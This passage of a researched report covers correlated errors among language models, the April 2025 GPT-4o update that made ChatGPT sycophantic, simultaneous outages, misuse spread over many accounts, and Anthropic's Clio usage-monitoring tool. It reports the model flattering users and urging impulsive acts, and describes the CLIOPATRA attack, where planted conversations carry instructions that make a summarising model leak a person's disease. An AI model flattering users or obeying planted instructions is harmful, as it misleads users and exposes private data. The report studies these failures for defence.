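Deployers can reduce shared failures by using different models only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. One, from the AI platform Hugging Face, had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models and 14,042 questions. Two models that both answer correctly always agree, so for each pair the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often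 they chose the same wrong answer.

On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The models' differences from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies.

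Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset with enough information to test this. The more worrying result is that more accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often. On Helm, agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model, and by more when both were accurate, even if the models came from different companies. If that pattern has continued, switching providers protects less now than it did with the models in this study, which date from 2025 or earlier.

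Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. Some of the applicants in the 20% were presumably a poor match for the job, so not all of them were turned down by mistake.

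The study is also relevant to how providers monitor their own models. When one model marked another's answers, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct. Sharma and colleagues used Claude models to rate Claude conversations for signs of harm. The rating model could have accepted false claims that it would also have made, which would make the rates they reported too low.

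### Whether shared errors reach human forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measures the errors that models share when they predict real events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, so asking all three was only slightly more informative than asking one. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

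The 0.77 figure exaggerates the models' shared bias. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If three excellent forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, each has an error of 0.7, though none of them is biased. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. This suggests that the models have something more in common, but the human figures come from other research on different questions.

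Shared errors do more damage if people adopt them. Spiro checked whether human forecasts had moved towards what the models would predict, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The forecasts had moved slightly in that direction (a correlation of 0.20), but they had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After accounting for the movement towards the truth, Spiro found no detectable influence from AI (p = 0.36).

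This is weak evidence that people are unaffected. By Spiro's own calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as its best estimate. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than the models and have little reason to copy them. The timing is also a problem, because the "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023 onwards, when ChatGPT was about two months old and the three models in the study did not yet exist. A fair test would study people with less expertise after they had used AI models regularly for several years.

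### How much agreement is too much

A researcher needs some idea of how much agreement to expect before calling it excessive. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examines the evidence for concern about monoculture. Garg and Raghavan had both helped establish that concern, Garg through Kim and colleagues' study and Raghavan through the hiring theorem.

Models can make the same errors simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, so that every model answers 95% of them correctly, and half are hard, so that every model answers 25% correctly. Each model is wrong on 40% of the questions overall, and multiplying the two error rates suggests that two models would both be wrong on 16%. The real figure is about 28%, even if the models' errors are independent on each question. Some wrong answers are also more tempting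 than others, so two models that miss the same question are more likely to choose the same wrong answer.

When Jo and colleagues allowed for question difficulty, most of the excess correlation in the leaderboard data disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would make the affected questions look hard. In a second experiment, they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, and found almost no excess correlation. It reappeared as they added models from other companies, whose answers showed that the questions weren't hard for every model. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence, and concluded that nobody can yet tell which explanation fits the Helm data.

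Aggregate risk often doesn't depend on why models fail together. An applicant with an unusual CV that every model misreads gets no interviews, whether the models inherited a common flaw or the CV is simply hard to interpret. The variance formula likewise uses the same correlation whatever its cause. The cause does matter when choosing a remedy, because using more varied models would help with a flaw that only some of them have, but not with a CV that any model would misread.

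Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether agreement does the harm that critics expect. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many algorithms the employers use, though a shared algorithm changes which ten. Someone rejected by one firm won't necessarily be rejected by the rest, because once the top-ranked applicant has a job, the runner-up moves to the top of the shared list. Hedden and Raghavan also give models in which monoculture makes the exclusion of whole social groups more likely, less likely or neither, and find none of the models obviously more realistic than the others. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in 90.

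Hedden and Raghavan reject the objection that monoculture takes away people's control over their prospects, since some arguments about control count against monoculture and others favour it. They accept two other objections, both about information. Using a single algorithm loses the benefit of combining several independent judgements, as in the hiring example above. A single algorithm also tends to favour familiar types of candidate, so employers learn little about unfamiliar ones. Packaging many algorithms into one shared system could solve both problems, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

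Their argument about exclusion works because the number of jobs is fixed. They acknowledge that if every firm hired anyone who scored above a set threshold, more people would find work when the firms used different algorithms. Many uses of AI are closer to the threshold case, because the number of people who get wrong medical advice or have their bank accounts frozen by mistake isn't fixed. A shared fault can therefore increase the number of people whom every service fails.

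How much a developer can reduce such failures without collecting more data depends on their cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines the chance that several models trained on one dataset all fail the same person. Some failures come from randomness in training, and training the models separately with fresh randomness makes it less likely that they will all fail. Others come from the data. If a dataset contains nobody from a small group of qualified people, every model trained on it may reject members of that group, however many times the developer retrains. A dataset just large enough to contain one such person on average has about a 37% chance of containing none. Three times as much data reduces that chance to 5%, and seven times as much reduces it to 0.1%.

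### The flattering update of April 2025

A shared fault can get past a provider's tests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model didn't only flatter users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, as copied on Longterm Wiki.

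OpenAI had combined several changes to the model, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A larger group would not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. The Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied had the same weakness. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release evaluations tested for it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the results of the evaluations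 and the user test were favourable.

OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage and user feedback. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that users were meanwhile complaining about the model's tone. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

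OpenAI's account concerns only ChatGPT, so it describes one fault reaching hundreds of millions of people through one application. Deployers of other applications may find such a fault harder to detect. OpenAI had the prompts, the answers, the ratings and the total volume, which is more than any deployer has, and it still needed two days of complaints and monitoring to recognise a change that some of its own testers had sensed before release. Central control of the model let the fault spread quickly, but it also let OpenAI remove the fault for everyone within days.

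### The outages of 3 September 2026

Outages are easier to recognise. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all had problems at once. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down together, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) summarises what three companies reported. Errors across several Claude models disrupted Anthropic's website, its coding tool Claude Code, its workplace assistant Cowork, and the API through which other companies' software uses the models. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI lost its American APIs, its web and mobile services, and Grok on the social network X. Some of them were down for about three and a half hours, and the company confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis.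 OpenAI said that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for about half an hour, and its status page recorded a second period of errors later.

Duke University OIT's *AI* (2026), a notice from one affected organisation, warned of disruption to ChatGPT, Codex and any other application that relied on OpenAI's models. It said the outage was "not specific to Duke University", which the university could not have established from its own logs. Its IT office presumably learned this from the companies' status pages, one of which it cited in a later update about Claude.

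Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", which means that other companies were using the Memphis centre. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* mentions a deal to rent out all the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The article also reports speculation that people locked out of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that OpenAI's problems began after the others', which fits that explanation. But OpenAI attributed its problems to a routing error, and the timing may be a coincidence.

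Either mechanism would make a second provider a less reliable backup. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time. If their outages are unrelated, the backup will also be down for 1% of the main provider's downtime. If their outages have a correlation of 0.1, that rises to about 11%. Rented data centres can create such a correlation between models that have no code or training data in common, and customers moving from one provider to another can create it even between companies that share nothing.

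A smaller incident that autumn involved only one model. On 19 November, requests to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna produced unusually many errors for 56 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *OpenAI API problems on 19 November 2026* (2026). The same day, GitHub's *Degraded availability for GPT-6 Luna in Copilot* (2026) reported trouble with that model in GitHub's coding assistant. Both companies publish status pages, so anyone can match the two incidents, but no equivalent page exists for wrong answers that arrive on time.

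### Writing that grows more alike

In the example at the start of this section, sharing a model made the days differ more but the applications more alike on any given day. Something similar may be slowly happening to people's writing. When people ask a model to polish their drafts, each draft may improve while the drafts as a group become more similar.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models this process mathematically. It describes a writer's style by how often the writer uses various words, constructions and other features. Each time the writer gets help from a model, their style moves slightly towards a mixture of the style they prefer and the model's style. If the model's style makes up 30% of the mixture for everyone, the differences between writers eventually shrink to 70% of what they would have been. If writers adopt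 the model's style entirely, the differences disappear. If each assisted draft moves the writer 2% of the remaining distance, half the change happens within about 35 drafts.

Retraining the model on what people write with its help changes the style they converge on, but it doesn't make their writing more alike as long as everyone gives the model the same weight. Models that adapt to each writer can preserve distinct styles. Thejaswi and colleagues also find that writers may conform more than is good for the group, for much the same reason that both firms bought the hiring algorithm. A writer gains clarity by conforming, while the loss of variety falls mostly on everyone else.

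Kim and colleagues ran their simulations on synthetic data, so the results can't show how large the effect is in real writing. For that, they cite experiments in which AI assistance made people's texts and ideas more similar, and large studies that found words typical of language models spreading through scientific abstracts. Some of this convergence is useful, because shared conventions make a paper easier to read. Switching to another model may not restore much of the lost variety. They cite a 2025 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that different language models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's responses do.

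## Misuse spread over many accounts and applications

Dispersed misuse is deliberate, unlike the harms in the previous two sections, which can happen without anyone intending them. To find such misuse, an observer has to work out which ordinary-looking conversations are part of the same effort.

Random sampling helps much less here than it does with accumulated harm. In the fictional model's fraud, one person sent 20 harmless-looking requests to 20 applications. Suppose all 20 arrived on one day, and an observer read a random 1% of that day's 100 million conversations. The observer would have less than a 2% chance of seeing two or more of the requests, and one alone would reveal nothing. An observer who read half the conversations would see about ten of the requests, but they would be scattered among 50 million other conversations.

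### Connecting one account to another

Investigators look for details that separate accounts share, such as registration and payment information, network addresses, hours of activity, and the wording or structure of requests. Some matches will be coincidences when there are many accounts to compare. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs. If one in a million pairs of unrelated accounts matches on some detail, the provider will find about 500,000 coincidental matches. If it looks for pairs that match on two independent details, each equally rare, it can expect fewer than one.

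That reasoning fails when the details are related. Employees of one firm may share an office network, a company credit card, working hours and a set of standard prompts simply because they work together. Combining signals therefore filters out accounts that match by chance, but not accounts that belong to an ordinary group of people.

The provider holds most of these signals for customers who sign up with it directly. When a customer buys access through a cloud host or a reseller, the host or reseller may hold the payment details instead. A deployer often knows its own users better than the provider does, but it can't compare them with the users of other applications. If one person uses two deployers' applications, the provider receives the requests under two business accounts and usually can't tell that they come from the same person. Deployers could attach a coded identifier for each user,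 but the identifiers would match only if the person gave both deployers the same detail and both coded it in the same way.

Providers can therefore find misuse spread over their own accounts much more easily than misuse spread over other companies' applications. In all the cases below, the operators or their resellers controlled the accounts. Nobody knows how much dispersed misuse passes through the applications of innocent deployers.

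### Accounts that looked suspicious only as a group

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes three cases that Anthropic found with a tool that groups similar conversations, the same tool Sharma and colleagues later used. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were automated and coordinated to produce spam. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic bans such content but doesn't usually remove an account for a single violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In the third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude.

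Tamkin and colleagues don't give the number of accounts in any of these cases. They explain that a search for identical text would have missed several of the cases, whereas Clio grouped the requests by meaning. Authorised staff then reviewed the suspicious groups, because Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's results.

Clio shows only what happens in conversations, so Anthropic could not tell from it whether the spam had fooled any search engine. It also finds only patterns that many conversations share, so it is poorly suited to catching a fraud that involves 20 requests. Tamkin and colleagues add that it can miss misuse split across different models, and that it cannot prove that any kind of misuse is absent. A provider that searched for coordinated accounts and found none would therefore have only weak evidence for a safety case.

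### Scams and propaganda

Some operations use a model for so many routine tasks that they reveal a lot about themselves. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI describes a romance scam against Indonesian men, very likely run from Cambodia. It banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. The scammers had used its models to write advertisements for a fake dating agency, automate some of the chat with victims, translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and write daily reports on how much money each victim might still pay. A deployer that handled only the translations might have noticed little unusual.

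OpenAI doesn't explain what first connected the accounts, though a few users identified themselves as scam workers. One gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. OpenAI estimates that the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. It bases this mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested that they were taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify this, and workers who report to a supervisor may well exaggerate.

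The same report covers a second scam, in which fake law firms offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. The scammers most often used ChatGPT to translate their messages. OpenAI's only evidence of how much they took from each victim was again the scammers' own claims. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers had impersonated provided evidence from outside the company. The FBI warned that the scam targeted vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

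Influence operations are a little easier to assess because their output is public. People using a cluster of ChatGPT accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar generated batches of short comments, which appeared on X and Telegram under accounts apparently based in different parts of the world. Some posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. The number of posts a model writes is therefore a poor guide to how many people see them, and, as the persuasion experiments showed, seeing a post does not necessarily change how someone votes.

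OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, and those in the first cluster uploaded a work report describing their objectives. OpenAI matched the generated text to posts on X, most of which had little or no visible engagement.

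OpenAI separately identified X accounts spreading a false story about stolen ChatGPT data. None of them appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could not have found them from its usage records alone. It judged that they probably belonged to the same network as the X accounts posting the tariff material, because they repeatedly interacted with those accounts in public. OpenAI could not determine which institution the people behind the tariff material worked for.

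### Sixteen million ordinary requests

The largest documented cases of dispersal concern distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models, but in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of violating its terms by distilling Claude. By Anthropic's count, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. This averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

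Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with clear reasoning. Any consultancy might write the same prompt. It became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting one narrow ability.

Other signals helped identify who was responsible. Accounts in the DeepSeek campaign shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. That campaign had only about 150,000 exchanges, less than 1% of the total, so volume alone might not have exposed it. Anthropic attributed the Moonshot campaign, which had 3.4 million exchanges, by matching technical details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The MiniMax campaign had more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic compared their timing with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released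 a new model during that campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

These records show what the accounts asked for but not how much the answers improved anyone's model. Anthropic argues that a significant part of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation and that this strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that argument, and its counts of accounts and exchanges are better evidence than its claims about their effect.

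In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

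Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It dates DeepSeek's use of several American models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until September 2025. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### When ordinary customers look coordinated

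Anthropic lists enormous volume in a few areas and highly repetitive requests among the hallmarks of distillation. Many legitimate applications have both, because their software sends the same instructions to the model every time someone uses them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a distillation campaign is hard to distinguish from a large business customer or someone running benchmark tests.

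Even an accurate detector can flag many honest accounts. Suppose 24,000 of a provider's 20 million accounts are fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one honest account in 1,000. It will flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 20,000 honest ones, so nearly half of the flagged accounts will be honest.

Resellers make it harder to separate misuse from ordinary use. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Blocking the whole network would also cut off customers who had no part in the distillation.

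The harm from wrongly flagging a customer depends on how the provider responds. A human reviewer can clear an honest customer, and a banned customer knows to complain. But the agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and SecureWorld reports that the advisory recommends against telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way of knowing. If that customer were a deployer, everyone who used its application would get worse answers too.

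### Operations that use several providers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the groups OpenAI banned increasingly seemed to be using more than one AI model. For example, a likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models.

A case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows that one provider may see only a small part of a misuse campaign. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The status reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI had banned one ChatGPT account, and it knew about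 the rest mainly because that account's user had asked for help editing the reports.

When someone splits an operation between providers, each provider misses a larger share of the connections between requests than of the requests themselves. Suppose someone divides a large number of requests at random among four providers. Each provider receives about a quarter of the requests but only about a sixteenth of the possible pairs. If the providers work separately, they can compare about a quarter of all pairs in total. The remaining three-quarters are pairs of requests sent to different providers, and only someone who combines the providers' records can compare them.

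The agencies recommend correlating activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the aggregators that sell access to many models. SecureWorld comments that competing AI companies have no established way to share so much information. They do have a narrower agreement, signed in March 2025, under which members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, voluntarily exchange information about threats. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the three companies were using the Forum to detect distillation.

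The agreement covers only some of the misuse described above. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, members share information about flaws in models, capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, and threats, which it defines as unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them. Distillation through fraudulent accounts fits that definition, but a romance scammer's request for a translation doesn't obviously fit any of the three categories.

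Membership is also limited. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They did not include the developer of Grok, one of the four model families in the agencies' advisory. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) mentions plans to try sharing with other frontier developers. It reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and other material, but not how many operations this helped to stop. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, especially about distillation.

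Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. An indicator, such as a network address used by a known group, helps one provider find an operation that another has already discovered. If every provider has seen too little of an operation to become suspicious, none of them has an indicator to share. To find such an operation, providers would have to compare the records of customers none of them suspects, and those records would still leave out anyone running a model on their own machines.

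## How a model provider can analyse usage without reading conversations

Providers have difficulty searching millions of conversations for patterns, because users tell chatbots about private matters such as illnesses, debts and unannounced products, and because staff could not read that many. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which produced the disempowerment rates and contributed to some of the account bans described above. A language model reads the conversations, and analysts see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, but most research on it uses the old name.

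### From a conversation to a cluster

Suppose someone asks Claude for help writing to their landlord in Leeds, Mr Hughes, about a damp bedroom. Clio first has a small model answer a fixed set of questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants and what language the conversation is in. Tamkin and colleagues call each answer a facet. The model has instructions to leave out anything that identifies a person, so the main facet should read something like "the user wants help writing to a landlord about repairs".

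An embedding model then turns that sentence into a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list marks a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and an algorithm called k-means sorts the points into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With k in the thousands, the letter to Mr Hughes might be grouped with a few hundred other complaints about rented housing.

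Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. For each remaining cluster, a larger model reads a sample of the facets, along with some from other clusters for contrast, and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. A model then rates each description for privacy, and Clio removes the clusters whose descriptions fail. A model arranges the rest into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen broad headings and work down to narrow topics, such as letters about damp.

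Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 per 100,000 conversations, at 2024 prices. Analysing all of the fictional model's 100 million daily conversations would cost about $49,000 a day, which a large provider could afford.

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations, generated on known topics in 15 languages. Clio sorted 94% of them correctly into 20 broad categories. On a similar set about harmful topics, it sorted 84% correctly, a drop that Anthropic attributes partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material. Anthropic staff also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The errors were mostly in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which left some topics out. Clio put about 3% of conversations in clusters where they didn't clearly belong.

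These clustering figures all concern topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns against applying them to facets that ask a model to judge Claude's behaviour or the user's feelings, and studies of harm usually need such facets. A model told to find a problem in every conversation will do so. Clio's instructions also slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harm, and two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using clusters to learn what kinds of problem exist, and a classifier with fixed categories to count them. The disempowerment rates came from severity ratings rather than cluster sizes, so they avoid some of these problems, but the model may still have rated conversations badly.

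### Clio in safety work

Besides finding coordinated accounts, Anthropic has used Clio to look for problems that nobody had predicted. When it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer in October 2024, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability, then adjusted its safeguards and acted against some accounts. It did the same with political conversations before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules prohibited.

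Anthropic also used Clio to check its other safety classifiers. For each cluster, Tamkin and colleagues compared the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged with a model's rating of how concerning the conversations were. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements exposed mistakes. The classifiers wrongly flagged CV advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Finding such mistakes may be Clio's most useful contribution to a safety case, because they affect any harm rate that a provider calculates from a classifier.

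Clio's safety runs omit much of the privacy protection. They have no minimum cluster size and no privacy check on the descriptions, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts and read flagged conversations. Anthropic's safety staff therefore do read some conversations, and they use Clio to help choose which ones. These runs can still find only patterns that many conversations share.

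### An attack that plants conversations

Clio's research runs keep all the safeguards. When Anthropic tested them on 5,000 conversations, almost no private information appeared in the cluster descriptions, and none remained after the final check. But the safeguards are heuristic. Each depends on a model following instructions or on a rule of thumb about cluster size, and nobody has proved a limit on what a description can reveal. Tamkin and colleagues chose this approach because formal guarantees are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions.

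*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), first posted in March 2026, tested Clio's safeguards against an attacker who wants to learn what disease a particular person has discussed with a chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size, can open accounts, and can read the published descriptions. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's. These conversations join the target's cluster, bring it up to the minimum size, and contain instructions that get the summarising model to repeat the target's details.

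Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's. They targeted 100 artificial medical conversations, mixing each with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset, and 49 chats they had planted. When Clio ran on Qwen models, an attacker who answered only if a description named a disease could answer in 65% of cases and was almost always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic designed Clio's instructions, the attacker could answer in 17% of cases and made no mistakes. A more elaborate attack, which used a language model to interpret the descriptions, was right 39% of the time with Claude. Guessing from the person's age, gender and symptom alone was right 22% of the time.

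The attack gets harder as the dataset grows. In tests with Claude models where the attacker knew five symptoms, confident extraction succeeded for 26% of targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The method also worked in a test on coding requests, where it recovered a secret key for an online service from 56% of targets. Those targets had explicitly asked for the key to appear unchanged, which probably helped.

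The confident attacks produced 163 descriptions that revealed the disease to the attacker, and Clio's privacy check flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the best possible score, often on the grounds that they contained no names or places and that age and gender were common information. Using a stronger model as the checker made no difference. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have built analysis systems that rely on similar safeguards. Annamalai and colleagues argue that related attacks could work on those systems too, but they haven't tested this.

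When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the general risk and described defences it was exploring, including better filters for sensitive content. In August 2026 it published the results of a privacy audit. Researchers at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit to identify users from a set of published clusters, and identified nobody. The audit's threat model did not include planted conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the reward, because it publishes a study's sampling dates only afterwards and because random sampling would pick up few planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers now help design these studies, so those researchers or people they know could have the details in advance.

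Sampling makes the attack much less practical. Suppose a study takes 250,000 conversations from one day of the fictional model's traffic, or one in 400. An attacker would have to plant about 20,000 conversations for 49 to be sampled, which is well within reach of the networks that distilled Claude. But the target's conversation would also have only a one in 400 chance of being sampled, and the attacker can't improve those odds. An attacker willing to expose any user, rather than a particular one, would have a better chance. A provider that analysed every conversation, as a search for rare harms would require, would lose this protection.

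### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy offers a proof instead. It limits how much any one record can change the chance of any published result, usually by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, a paper that applies the idea to chatbot conversations, give the standard definition. A randomised analysis M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of results E,

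Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy a record can lose. At ε = 0.1, a single record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. The limit rises to 2.7 times at ε = 1 and 22,000 times at ε = 10, which protects very little. A second term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions to these limits, often one in 100,000.

The inequality has to hold for every possible dataset, including one full of planted conversations, and it doesn't depend on how well a model follows instructions. However, the privacy losses from two analyses of the same records at ε = 0.5 add up to ε = 1, so an analyst with a fixed limit on total privacy loss can't keep querying the records indefinitely.

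### Why the guarantee hides rare events

The simplest way to publish a count privately is to add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is symmetrical and has a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the error is also 1/ε, however large the true count is.

| ε | Average error | Error on a count of 1,000 | Error on a count of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1% | 200% |
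| 0.01 | 100 | 10% | 2,000% |

At ε = 0.1, a count of 1,000 might come out as 992 or 1,013, which hardly matters. But a count of five comes out at zero or below about 30% of the time, and a count of zero comes out at five or more just as often. The published figure would therefore be useless for telling whether there had been five serious attempts to make a weapon or none.

Better engineering can't fix this. Suppose a provider builds an alarm with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, and it goes off by mistake on 1% of days when nothing has happened. On a day with five real cases, the probability that it goes off can be at most 1.65%, which is 1% multiplied by e^0.1 once for each case. An alarm that reliably detected five conversations would reveal that they had taken place, which the guarantee is meant to prevent. At ε = 1, the limit is loose enough to allow a useful alarm for five cases, but not for one.

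Discovering a kind of harm that nobody had thought of is harder still. Publishing a new category such as "sabotaging insulin pumps" would reveal that somebody had asked about it, so a provider using private methods publishes a new category only if its noisy count passes a threshold. At ε = 1, with δ at one in 100,000, a standard threshold is about 12, and a category with five conversations has less than a one in 1,000 chance of passing it.

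Accuracy depends on the number of cases, not the rate. In the fictional model's traffic, a harm that occurs once in every 100,000 conversations happens 1,000 times a day, so noise with an average size of 10 is smaller than the variation that chance produces. A provider with all the traffic can therefore count such a harm privately and accurately. The noise becomes a problem when the data comes from a small sample or a single application, or when the harm is so severe that even five cases are too many.

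### Protecting a conversation or a person

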